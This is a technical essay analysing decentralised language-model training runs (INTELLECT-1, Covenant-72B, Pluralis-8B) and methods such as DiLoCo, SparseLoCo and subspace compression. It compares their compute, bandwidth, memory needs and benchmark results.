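INTELLECT-1 is clearly in the same class as these models, but not at the top of it. It beats Falcon-7B, which used almost the same compute, on MMLU and GSM8K. It scores lower on HellaSwag than every other model in the table, including two that used 30% less compute. LLaMA-13B, which used 30% more compute, scores well above it on all three benchmarks.

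The models also differ in their data, which muddies the comparison. More than half of INTELLECT-1's training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and in the last phase the share rose to 80%. That probably helped with exam questions and may have hurt on everyday text. (A version for chat scores 49.9 on MMLU, but its training drew on the outputs of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, so it's no guide to how well the pooled run went.)

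Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single capability score. INTELLECT-1 scores about 98, close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model from around the same time with similar compute. So DiLoCo did not severely degrade the model, but the comparison is too rough to reveal a loss equivalent to 20% or even 50% of the compute. Measuring any loss would require training the same model on the same data in one cluster, which nobody has done.

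### The replica penalty

Google researchers made that comparison for smaller models in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with both ordinary data parallelism and DiLoCo. The DiLoCo runs had 1, 2, 4 or 8 replicas and synchronised every 30 steps. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the replicas split every batch, so adding replicas did not increase the total amount of data. The researchers searched for the best learning rates and batch size for each combination of model size and training setup. They then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, with at most 4 replicas.

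The percentages below show how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than that of ordinary data parallelism.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as the model gets larger. With two replicas, it disappears in the larger models. This is possible because the outer optimiser itself improves training. DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, beat ordinary training at every size from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters.

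These small percentages matter because loss falls very slowly with compute. In the fits of Charles and colleagues, loss under ordinary training falls with the 0.095 power of model size. Compute grows with the square of model size, so loss falls with about the 0.048 power of compute. With 8 replicas at 2.4 billion parameters, loss is 1.1% too high, and making up for it takes about 1.011^(1/0.048) ≈ 1.26 times the compute. This multiple is the replica penalty. At 35 million parameters, the same calculation gives a penalty of 2.2.

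Epoch AI interprets the results as a 1.5-fold compute penalty for 8 replicas, which falls between these two values. It then extrapolates that if every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute by 1.5, 10,000 nodes (8^4.43) would need 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6 times the compute of a centralised run. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, but I think that understates the problem, because the answer depends almost entirely on which model size supplies the starting value.

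Starting from 1.26, the value at 2.4 billion parameters, gives 2.8 times the compute at 10,000 nodes, while starting from 2.2, the value at 35 million parameters, gives 34 times.

The little evidence on how the penalty behaves beyond 8 replicas is discouraging. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes scaling past 8 replicas without significant degradation as a known challenge. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports tests with up to 128 replicas on small models, again with 30 steps between synchronisations. At 128, DiLoCo's loss was 16.5% higher than that of ordinary data parallelism. By the conversion above, closing that gap would take more than 20 times the compute, whereas Epoch AI's rule gives 2.6 times. The conversion is crude when extrapolated this far, and larger models would probably do better, but the penalty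 in these tests clearly grew faster than the rule predicts. A modified way of combining the replicas reduced the gap to 9.7%.

Batch size is one likely reason. Charles and colleagues estimate from their fits that the best total batch size grows only as about the 0.34 power of the number of replicas. Going from 8 replicas to 10,000 would make the best total batch 11 times as large but shrink each replica's share about 110-fold. Douillard and colleagues warn that replicas become unstable when their own batches are too small. Keeping each replica's batch large enough to avoid this would make the total batch far too large and waste much of the compute.

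It's also unclear how far the improvement with model size continues. The separate fits of Charles and colleagues imply that 4 replicas should beat ordinary training by about 0.35% at 10 billion parameters, but the measured loss was 0.3% higher. The fits predict losses only to within a few percentage points, so they can't reliably predict differences this small.

The time between synchronisations also matters. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate longer gaps better, in tests of up to 300 steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite at 1,000 steps, a gap that made little difference to a model of 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt models of 600 million and 1.5 billion. A home pool would need many replicas and long gaps, but no published test combines thousands of replicas with gaps of 300 or 1,000 steps.

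### The same run on gaming cards

Training a 10-billion-parameter model takes 160 GB of memory before activations, at 16 bytes per parameter. That is five times what an RTX 5090 has, so no gaming card could have held a replica. Even the H100 servers, with 640 GB each, had to divide the parameters, gradients and optimiser data among their eight chips, which exchanged them constantly over NVLink. DiLoCo adds to the memory requirement because its outer optimiser needs the starting parameters, its running total and the differences. Prime Intellect kept these in the servers' main memory, where they take about 120 GB at 4 bytes per value, far more than most gaming computers have.

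Home internet would have been a smaller problem. If RTX 4090s had enough memory to hold the model, about 670 of them would match the arithmetic throughput of 112 H100s. With the same total batch and utilisation, 100 steps would take 38 minutes. Uploading 20 GB at 60 Mbit/s would take 44 minutes, so the cards would spend 46% of their time computing. Synchronising every 500 steps would raise that to 81%. But the run would have 670 replicas instead of 14, five times as many as in the largest test above, and each would process fewer than three texts of 8,192 tokens per step.

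INTELLECT-1 also used only about 1/170 of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP run. A compute-optimal model for that larger budget has about 290 billion parameters, so each replica would need at least eight of these H100 servers just to fit in memory, and each synchronisation would carry 29 times as much data. Covenant-72B, a later run, reached 72 billion parameters with stronger compression. Pluralis-8B addressed the memory problem by splitting one model across many small cards.

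## Covenant-72B: 72 billion parameters with compressed updates

Covenant-72B has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, yet each participant uploaded a tenth as much data per synchronisation. Covenant AI trained the 72.7-billion-parameter model over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). That takes about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is eight times INTELLECT-1's total but about a twentieth of 10^25.

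Each node was a server with at least eight NVIDIA B200 data-centre accelerators. Anyone with such a server could join, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point. The software combined updates from at most 20 nodes per round, and from 16.9 on average. The run had 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, which comes to 91 days if it never stopped.

In its blog post *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz called Covenant-72B the largest completed run of its kind as of April 2026. It's unclear whether a larger one has finished since. The developers of *Teutonic I*, a later decentralised model, say nobody has independently reproduced its benchmark results. The trillion-parameter run in the post's title was only a plan. A dense, compute-optimal model of that size would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 62 years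 at the speed of the Covenant run.

### How SparseLoCo shrinks an update

Covenant AI used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. As in DiLoCo, every node trains its own replica between synchronisations. But a SparseLoCo node sends only about 1.6% of the differences per round and saves the rest for later. In each round, a node does the following:

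1. It trains for 30 steps and computes the difference Δ between the starting parameters and its own.
2. It adds 95% of its leftover e, the part of earlier updates that it hasn't sent. The total is a = 0.95e + Δ.
3. It divides each parameter matrix into blocks of 64 × 64 values and picks the 64 largest of the 4,096 values in each block, ignoring their signs.
4. It rounds each of these to one of four levels and sends them with their positions.
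5. It subtracts what it sent from a, and the result is the new leftover.
6. It downloads the other nodes' updates, averages them all, and subtracts the average from the shared parameters.

The leftover keeps small but steady changes from getting lost. Suppose a parameter moves by 0.01 in every round, and a value has to reach 0.03 to be among the largest in its block. The accumulated change grows from 0.01 to 0.0195, 0.0285 and then 0.0371, so the node sends it in the fourth round. If the parameter moved back and forth at random, the changes would mostly cancel out and the node would rarely send an update for it.

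The leftover also seems to replace the momentum in DiLoCo's outer optimiser, which SparseLoCo omits. In tests on a 512-million-parameter model with 8 replicas, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76 with outer momentum and 2.87 without it. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 when it sent 3.1% of the values and 2.79 when it sent 0.8%, compared with 2.69 for ordinary data parallelism. By the rough conversion used for INTELLECT-1, SparseLoCo would need about 8% more compute to match ordinary training when sending 3.1% of the values, and about twice the compute when sending 0.8%. Covenant-72B sends 1.6%, which is between these two settings, but its model is far larger.

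### One synchronisation in bytes

Each value that a node sends takes 2 bits for its level and 12 bits for its position (2^12 is 4,096). A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 131,072 bits for all its values at 32-bit precision. This 146-fold reduction matches the compression that Lidin and colleagues report. The reduction is about 37-fold relative to the 8-bit differences that INTELLECT-1's servers exchanged.

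An uncompressed update for 72.7 billion parameters is 291 GB and takes 6.5 hours to upload at 100 Mbit/s. Compression reduces the update to 2.0 GB and the upload time to 2.7 minutes.

Downloading is slower, because each node has to fetch every other node's update. With 20 nodes that is about 38 GB, or 50 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. The nodes exchanged updates through Cloudflare's online storage, so they didn't have to connect directly, but this didn't reduce the amount each had to download. That amount grows with the number of nodes, so in a pool of 1,000, each node would have to fetch 2 TB per round. A pool that large would need servers to add up the updates and send out the total.

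Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication per round, so the nodes spent 94.5% of their time computing. They also say the nodes had at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, which is inconsistent with the 70 seconds. At those speeds, the upload alone would take 145 seconds and the download about 10 minutes, cutting the share of time spent computing to between 60% and 70%. The reported communication time would be roughly right if the speeds were in megabytes rather than megabits per second, which would make them eight times faster. An earlier test with an 8-billion-parameter model has the same inconsistency, assuming it used the same compression.

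The 94.5% figure also counts the whole 20-minute window as computing, even if a server finishes its 30 steps early. Each server processed about 11.8 million tokens per window, which works out to about 540 TFLOP/s per B200. The chip is commonly rated at about 2,250 TFLOP/s for dense 16-bit arithmetic, so utilisation was about 24%, compared with 36–41% for INTELLECT-1.

### The quality of the model

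Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B against two other models trained over the internet and several conventionally trained models. They gave the models no worked examples in the prompts, so INTELLECT-1's scores differ from those in the earlier table. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
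|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

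Covenant-72B is roughly as good as K2 and slightly behind LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained with 75% more compute. Its lead on MMLU depends on the last phase of training, when Covenant AI switched from web text to a mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. That phase covered only 14 billion tokens but raised the MMLU score from 62.5, which was below both conventional models, to 67.1. The training data differ too much for the table to show whether compression made the model slightly worse, but the table does rule out a severe failure.

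Consilience, from Nous Research, shows that such a failure is possible. It used nearly five times the compute of INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven benchmarks compared, and its MMLU score is no better than guessing. Its nodes synchronised after every step, using a different compression method called DeMo. Lidin and colleagues tested a version from the project's first run, so it may not be the best Nous Research can do.

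### Checking the work of strangers

INTELLECT-1's organisers chose who could take part, but Covenant AI let anyone join and paid participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own currency. Because this gave people a reason to send in fake work, a program called Gauntlet scored the updates. It measured the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying an update, and rewarded updates that lowered the loss. To catch participants who copied someone else's work, it also compared how much an update helped on the text assigned to that participant and on other text. If the update helped less on the assigned text, the participant got a negative score. Gauntlet ran these tests on only a sample of the participants in each round, but it ran quicker checks on everyone.

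On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round, and Gauntlet used 16.9 of them. Some of the unused updates were faulty or suspicious, while others came from spare nodes, which Covenant AI wanted as replacements for any that dropped out. If every node trained for the full window, the participants did about 44% more computing than went into the model.

### How much room INTELLECT-1's methods left

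In December 2025, before Covenant AI published its results, Epoch AI argued that training over the internet could grow a lot without faster connections. Compared with INTELLECT-1's 8-bit updates, sending 4 bits per value would halve the traffic, and sending only a quarter of the values would cut it by another factor of four. The same connections could then support a model eight times as large. If the amount of training text grew in proportion, the run would use 64 times the compute.

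Epoch AI's next step was to let the servers keep training while they exchanged data. INTELLECT-1 computed for 38 minutes and then communicated for 7, so the communication would fit easily within the computing time. A model n times as large needs n times the traffic. It would also train on a bigger cluster, which by Epoch AI's estimate shortens the time between synchronisations by a factor of n^0.7. The communication still fits as long as 7n is less than 38/n^0.7, so n can be at most about 2.7. Epoch AI rounded this down to 2, which allows another fourfold increase in compute.

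Together these steps lead to a model of 160 billion parameters trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 256 times INTELLECT-1's compute. This estimate keeps INTELLECT-1's ratio of 100 tokens per parameter. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20, the same model would use only 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP this way therefore depends on training for much longer than is optimal for the model's size.

Covenant-72B supports the first step for model size. It is 7.3 times as large as INTELLECT-1, close to the predicted factor of eight, and its nodes synchronised every 30 training steps rather than every 100. Its compression was also stronger than Epoch AI assumed. But it used only eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, because it trained on about the same amount of text. It didn't test the second step, since the nodes stopped training during each exchange.

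More hardware would have helped more than a faster connection. At the run's average speed of about 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the network would need two years to reach 64 times INTELLECT-1's compute and more than five to reach 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had put the network's throughput at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 15 times higher. That figure is more than twice the combined 16-bit rating of 20 such servers, so the run can't have done useful work at that rate.

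### Training while the data is in transit

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) tested the overlap between communication and training that Epoch AI had in mind. They divided the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronised the fragments at different times, so the connection carried a steady stream of small updates. The replicas continued training while an update was in transit. When the combined result arrived a few steps later, each replica merged it with its own parameters, which had changed in the meantime.

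Douillard and colleagues trained models of 35 million to 4 billion parameters, mostly with two replicas. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.45, the same as with ordinary data parallelism. The run exchanged 11 TB instead of 4,418 TB, a 400-fold reduction. Letting updates arrive up to 10 steps late raised the loss by less than 0.2%, though the team recommends a delay of at most 5 steps.

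Training times for models of 10 and 100 billion parameters were only simulated. Keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required a bandwidth of 1 to 5 Gbit/s, at least 17 times the typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s. The required bandwidth did not grow with model size, because a larger model also takes longer to compute between exchanges.

The overlap may be fragile. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports that when the overlap was tested on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the division into fragments, training broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the original paper's settings. The tests suggest that the fragments not only smooth the traffic but are also essential for stability.

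Combined with SparseLoCo, streaming could make better use of a moderately fast connection. A 500 Mbit/s line can download 75 GB during the 20 minutes of computing, which is more than enough for Covenant-72B's 38 GB. A 100 Mbit/s line can download only 15 GB in that time, so a server using it would still have to wait.

### Not waiting for slow or failed nodes

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all replicas to stay in step, so one slow replica delays all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each replica trains at its own pace and exchanges fragments of the model with a central program that runs on CPUs. The program can proceed once one replica has sent its update, but it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. Replicas that have processed more data count for more in the average. A replica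 that fails drops out, and when it returns, it copies the current state from another.

The Google team tested this with 8 replicas on models of up to 9 billion parameters and found benchmark results similar to those of ordinary training. To test reliability, they simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo kept the chips doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary data parallelism that could drop failed chips and continue. Google DeepMind's web announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with 27%, but the lower figure is for a system that has to stop until the failed chips return.

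A pool of about 3,300 home computers that each drop out once a day would have the same number of interruptions. The method could probably cope with that rate, but it would have to manage thousands of replicas rather than 8. The researchers already saw a slight loss of quality at 16, partly because different replicas' updates point in almost unrelated directions and largely cancel when averaged. The average of M such updates of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of about √M, which is 4 for 16 replicas and 32 for 1,000. The researchers reduced this problem by averaging the directions and lengths separately.

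Two other experiments resemble conditions in a home pool. In one, the team mixed two generations of Google's chips, and the slowest replicas were about 20% slower than the fastest. When the program waited for every replica, the chips were busy 84% of the time. When it never waited, they were always busy, but the average score on text benchmarks fell from 54.4 to 51.4. A brief wait kept the chips busy and raised the score to 55.3. Gaming cards differ much more in speed, so fewer of them would finish within a brief wait.

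In the other experiment, the number of replicas rose from 4 to as many as 16 and then fell, as it would if spare chips were available only at certain times of day. Training took 62% of the usual time, with no clear loss of quality. Ordinary data parallelism with the same extra chips took 80%.

The largest practical test trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The data centres had connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, and Douillard reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

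In Google's compression tests, reducing updates from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09%, but reducing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Covenant-72B used 2 bits successfully, probably because SparseLoCo has each node save its rounding errors and correct them in later rounds.

### What a gaming card could contribute

According to BlockEden.xyz, NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang compared Covenant-72B to Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' home computers. The comparison is misleading about the hardware, because nobody could join the Covenant run with a gaming card. At 16 bytes per parameter, one replica needs 1.16 TB of memory before activations, which would take 49 RTX 4090s or 37 RTX 5090s to hold.

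SparseLoCo increases the memory requirement because the leftover has one value per parameter, which takes 291 GB at 32-bit precision. Covenant AI's software kept the leftover in the server's main memory during training and swapped it with the inner optimiser's data for each synchronisation. Streaming DiLoCo similarly uses main memory for its outer optimiser. For a model of 100 billion parameters, the method adds only 20 GB to the accelerators' memory, but the parameters and Adam's averages already take about 1,100 GB.

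For models that fit on one card, compression nearly eliminates the upload problem. In the earlier example of 100 RTX 4090s, SparseLoCo would shrink each update to about 41 MB, cutting the upload time from 13 minutes to 5.5 seconds. Even at 290 billion parameters, the compute-optimal size for 10^25 FLOP, a compressed update would be only 8 GB and take about 18 minutes to upload at 60 Mbit/s. But a replica of that model would be far too large for one card.

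A run of Covenant-72B's size wouldn't need an impractical number of consumer cards. At 30% utilisation, about 1,230 RTX 4090s could do the same arithmetic in 91 days. They would form 25 replicas of 49 cards each, only slightly more than the 20 replicas Covenant AI allowed. However, the cards in each replica would have to exchange activations and gradients throughout every step, and SparseLoCo doesn't compress that traffic.

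## Pluralis-8B: gaming and workstation cards sharing one model

For Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research compressed the traffic inside a replica and sent it over the internet. Most of the GPUs were gaming or workstation cards, so this run comes closer than any other real run to a pool of home computers.

*AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the run and its software, called Agora. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, Agora trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, which INTELLECT-1 also used. Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, about half of INTELLECT-1's total and 1/325 of 10^25. Each node had one card. Outsiders contributed 330 nodes over the course of the run, with about 60 connected at a time, and Pluralis ran another 44.

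The usual rule gives only 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP for a model and dataset of this size. Attention explains part of the difference. The token count may explain more, since Pluralis' *What is Agora?* gives 531.8 billion tokens for the same run. Using that count and including attention brings the total to about 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP. All of these figures come from Pluralis, which has venture-capital backers (Fortune, 2025) and therefore an interest in good results.

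### Earlier attempts

In 2020, Ryabinin and Gusev proposed Learning@home, in which volunteers would train a model too large for any one of their computers by each holding a few pieces of it. The design used a mixture-of-experts model, so if one volunteer dropped out, the rest could continue without the missing experts.

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin et al., 2023) applied the idea to pipelines. An ordinary pipeline is a fixed chain of nodes, so one failed node stops it. In SWARM, several interchangeable nodes hold each stage, and each batch goes through whichever nodes are free. In the essay *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Pluralis founder Long reports that SWARM trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200 Mbit/s connections at about half the normal speed.

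Pluralis first tried this publicly with Node0-7.5B in September 2025. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, says the run had 303 active participants and over 1,700 consumer-grade cards, many of them on connections slower than 100 Mbit/s. It processed 36 billion tokens in just over three weeks, or about 20,000 tokens per second. The nodes had to exchange gradients at every step, and the exchanges often failed even with 64-fold compression. Some nodes averaged gradients with only 10% of the others. Pluralis-8B replaced this exchange and reached about 170,000 tokens per second, though it also had stricter entry requirements and many more powerful cards.

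### How a text passes through the pipeline

Pluralis-8B has 32 layers divided into seven stages. The first and last stages have six layers each, and the five middle stages have four each. The last stage also computes the model's predictions and the loss. Contributors could join only the middle stages.

Programs called trainers, which don't need a graphics card, coordinate the work. A trainer sends one text of 4,096 tokens to a node in the first stage and gets the activations back. It forwards them to a node in the second stage, and so on until the last stage returns the loss. The gradients then pass through the same nodes in reverse order. Each trainer handles one text at a time, so Agora needed 745 of them to keep all the cards busy. Pluralis lists them all as its own on the run's public dashboard.

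The trainers give more texts to faster nodes and skip nodes that stop responding. Each node discards its activations as soon as it sends them on. In the backward pass, the trainer resends the stage's input and the node repeats its forward pass, as in activation checkpointing.

The gradients have to go back through the same nodes because the replicas of a stage differ slightly. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues let the trainers choose new nodes for the backward pass. After 8,000 steps, the loss was about 0.4 higher than with fixed routes.

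A middle stage has about 900 million parameters, judging by the amount of data its nodes exchange. At 16 bytes per parameter, it would need about 14 GB, which fits on an RTX 4090, whereas the whole model would need 138 GB. Agora leaves more room on the GPU for activations by running the optimiser on the CPU and keeping its data in main memory.

### Cutting the activations 100-fold

The model represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers. At 32-bit precision, a text of 4,096 tokens therefore produces 671 Mbit of data at every boundary between stages. Uploading this would take 3.4 seconds at 200 Mbit/s and 11 seconds at 60 Mbit/s, while a middle stage's computation typically takes about 0.3 seconds.

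Pluralis shrinks these messages with a method called subspace networks. Each layer of a language model adds a correction to the 5,120 numbers that represent a token. Normally the correction can point in any direction in a 5,120-dimensional space. Pluralis restricts the corrections from all layers to combinations of the same 51 directions, so 51 numbers are enough to specify each correction.

In symbols, let U be a table with 5,120 rows and 51 columns, one for each allowed direction. The directions are at right angles to each other and have length one. A layer normally produces its correction by multiplying by a full matrix W. Pluralis instead sets

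W = ZUᵀ

and trains only Z, which has 51 columns. The result can therefore never leave the allowed directions. If X holds the activations and T is the fixed starting value of each token, which both sides know, the exchange works like this:

1. The sender computes (X − T)U, which has 51 numbers per token.
2. It sends those numbers.
3. The receiver multiplies them by Uᵀ and adds T, which gives back X exactly.

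Gradients travel the other way in the same form. Each message shrinks to 6.7 Mbit, which takes 0.11 seconds to upload at 60 Mbit/s.

Pluralis calls the compression lossless because the receiver gets exactly what the sender had. But the model is more restricted than a conventional one. Without the restriction, a model of the same shape would have about 12 billion parameters rather than 8.6 billion. The Pluralis-8B run didn't test whether this hurts the model's quality.

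### Averaging 5% of the parameters

Each middle stage had about 16 replicas, which also had to stay in sync. In Agora, every node updates its own copy of the stage using only its own gradients. Every 20 steps, the nodes average 5% of their parameters, taking a different 5% each time, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. The method is a version of SPARTA (sparse parameter averaging).

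Five percent of a middle stage is about 45 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they total about 1,450 Mbit, which takes 24 seconds to upload at 60 Mbit/s. Averaging all the parameters after every step would take 400 times as much traffic. The 400-fold reduction advertised for INTELLECT-1 depended on 8-bit rounding, which Agora doesn't use.

The cards keep training while the averaging runs in the background, so a node's parameters can change before the result arrives. Suppose a node has a parameter at 1.00 when a round starts, and the average across all nodes is 0.96. By the time the node receives this average, further training has moved its own value to 1.01. Replacing that value with 0.96 would discard the training done since the round started. Agora instead adds the difference between the average and the starting value: 1.01 + (0.96 − 1.00) = 0.97.

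Only Pluralis' own nodes calculated the averages, so contributors could drop out without spoiling a round for everyone else. In another test with the 1-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues made nodes fail on purpose. Training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% took part in the averaging, and recovered once the faulty nodes were gone. In the Pluralis-8B run, the averaging nodes that the team examined usually received 99–100% of the expected parameters. Contributors' nodes received the results less reliably, often missing a quarter of an update.

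The average traffic would fit a typical home connection. Each contributor processed about 80 texts per minute and uploaded two compressed messages per text, or about 18 Mbit/s. Averaging adds only 1.5 Mbit/s over time, but it comes in bursts on top of the other traffic. Pluralis required a download speed of at least 200 Mbit/s because its tests with simulated contributors showed more failed rounds at 50 and 100 Mbit/s. Even the failed rounds delivered nearly all the data, so the requirement may be stricter than necessary, but the tests didn't include the sudden slowdowns of real home connections.

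### The square-cube law and its limit

*SWARM Parallelism* argues that pipelines become more efficient as models grow, and calls this the square-cube law. The name refers to matrix multiplication, where the amount of arithmetic grows with the cube of the width while the amount of data grows only with the square.

The same thing happens in a pipeline. For each token, doubling the model's width quadruples a layer's arithmetic but only doubles the size of the message to the next stage, so a card of the same speed needs half the bandwidth to stay busy. Putting more layers in a stage also helps, because the card does more work between messages of the same size.

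Compression may also improve with model size. Pluralis used 40 directions for its test model, which was 2,048 numbers wide, and 51 for Pluralis-8B, which is 2.5 times as wide. Avraham and colleagues do not claim a general rule from two models.

For gaming cards, the law stops helping once the card's memory is full. A card with room for 1.5 billion parameters does the same arithmetic per token whether they form one wide layer or several narrow ones, but doubling the width doubles the traffic. Avraham and colleagues suggest adding stages when cards run out of memory, but in their calculation, the parameters in each stage still grow with the square of the width.

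In the 290-billion-parameter model with one layer per card, each card would do about 1.7 times as much arithmetic per token as a middle stage of Pluralis-8B and send 2.1 times the traffic before compression. A card would therefore need about 30% more bandwidth for the same amount of arithmetic, which slightly stronger compression would cancel out. So Pluralis-8B's method could plausibly handle the traffic of much larger models, but the square-cube law wouldn't make training them easier.

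Long also suggests building very large models by adding layers. He notes that a single layer of Llama 3 70B takes only about 2 GB at 16-bit precision and roughly 16 GB during training.

Each extra stage in Pluralis-8B also added a round trip, because every text returned to its trainer between stages. More trainers can hide the delay, but they put more load on the shared directory that the computers use to find each other. When contributors joined Pluralis-8B, lookups in that directory took 9 to 10 times as long as before. Pluralis has since tested a new version in which nodes pass activations directly to one another and a separate store keeps track of them. That test, Pluralis-13B, processed 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026. With 13 billion parameters, it used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, much less than the 8B run.

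### Speed and utilisation

Avraham and colleagues give these figures for a stable period between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The times are for one batch, which usually contained one text in the middle stages and about three in the others.

| | First stage | Each middle stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis' nodes | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Contributors' nodes | none | about 12 | none |
| Combined rated speed (TFLOP/s) | 4,030 | 5,345–5,711 | 8,061 |
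| Median wait for data | 19 ms | 128–150 ms | 23 ms |
| Median computing time | 293 ms | 255–306 ms | 501 ms |
| Utilisation | 38.9% | 18.6–22.4% | 36.0% |

Overall utilisation was 24.2%. The first and last stages came close to data-centre levels, while the middle stages, which the contributors ran, reached only about half as much. Part of the gap was deliberate, because the last stage limited the pipeline's speed and Pluralis kept more cards in the middle stages than it needed so that contributors leaving wouldn't slow the whole pipeline.

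The run processed 4.2 tokens per second for every TFLOP/s of rated speed. Pluralis' baseline, eight H100s training Llama 3.1 8B, processed 6.74, so Pluralis-8B was about 63% as efficient. Its roughly 105 cards together processed text about as fast as 25 H100s would have. This comparison covers only processing speed, not whether the model learned as much from each token.

Contributors' own cards were less busy than the middle-stage average suggests. Processing one text in a middle stage takes about 2.2 × 10^13 FLOP, not counting attention or repeated work, so a card processing 80 texts per minute does about 29 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic. That is 18% of an RTX 4090's dense rating and 14% of an RTX 5090's. The L40S, a data-centre card with 48 GB of memory, had the highest average of any card type, at 108 texts per minute, but used only about 11% of its rating.

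Faster cards didn't do much more work, because network delays limited throughput more than computing speed did. Contributors with the shortest delays processed 98 texts per minute, compared with 58 for those with the longest. The network explains only part of this difference, because over half of the nodes in the first group had L40S cards and none in the second did. Bandwidth above the 200 Mbit/s minimum made no visible difference.

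### Nodes that stayed for three or four days

Contributors' nodes left 607 times during the run, counting repeat departures by the same node. About 61 were connected at any time during the roughly 34 days in which outsiders could take part, which makes 2,074 node-days. The mean stay was 2,074 / 607 ≈ 3.4 days. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, or one per chip every 5.8 years. Each contributor's node left about 600 times as often as that.

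The departures were spread out at about 18 per day, and Agora assigned each new node to whichever stage needed it. Despite these departures, throughput stayed near 170,000 tokens per second except for two brief drops, one of which came when a middle stage lost many nodes at once.

New nodes took a long time to become useful. A node first downloaded its stage from cloud storage, about 11 GB including the optimiser's data. This copy could be hundreds of steps old, so the node spent 400 steps catching up by receiving averaged parameters without doing any training. For another 100 steps, it processed real texts to bring its optimiser up to date, but its own parameters still didn't count in the average. A step took about 49 seconds, so the 500-step warm-up lasted nearly seven hours.

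The warm-up of almost seven hours takes up about 8% of a 3.4-day stay. But it would rule out people who lend their card only overnight, because a node that joined for eight hours each night would have only about an hour left after warming up. Pluralis could shorten the warm-up by averaging more often, though this would increase traffic.

Agora also does little to protect against sabotage. It checks that new participants run unmodified software, but Pluralis' *Overview* still lists a defence against nodes that deliberately send false results as future work. Covenant AI's Gauntlet wouldn't transfer directly, because it tests whether an update improves the whole model and each Agora node holds only one stage of it.

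### What the loss curve can and can't tell

The training loss fell to 2.41 by the end of the run. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once and the loss rose. It recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. Since 1,000 steps took about 14 hours, the recovery probably took more than a day.

Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on the same data in a conventional cluster to see how much unreliable nodes harmed Pluralis-8B's training. The reference model's loss was slightly lower than Pluralis-8B's. But its run lasted only 27,000 steps, less than half as long as Pluralis-8B's, and ended well before the contributors left, so it can't show whether their departure did lasting damage.

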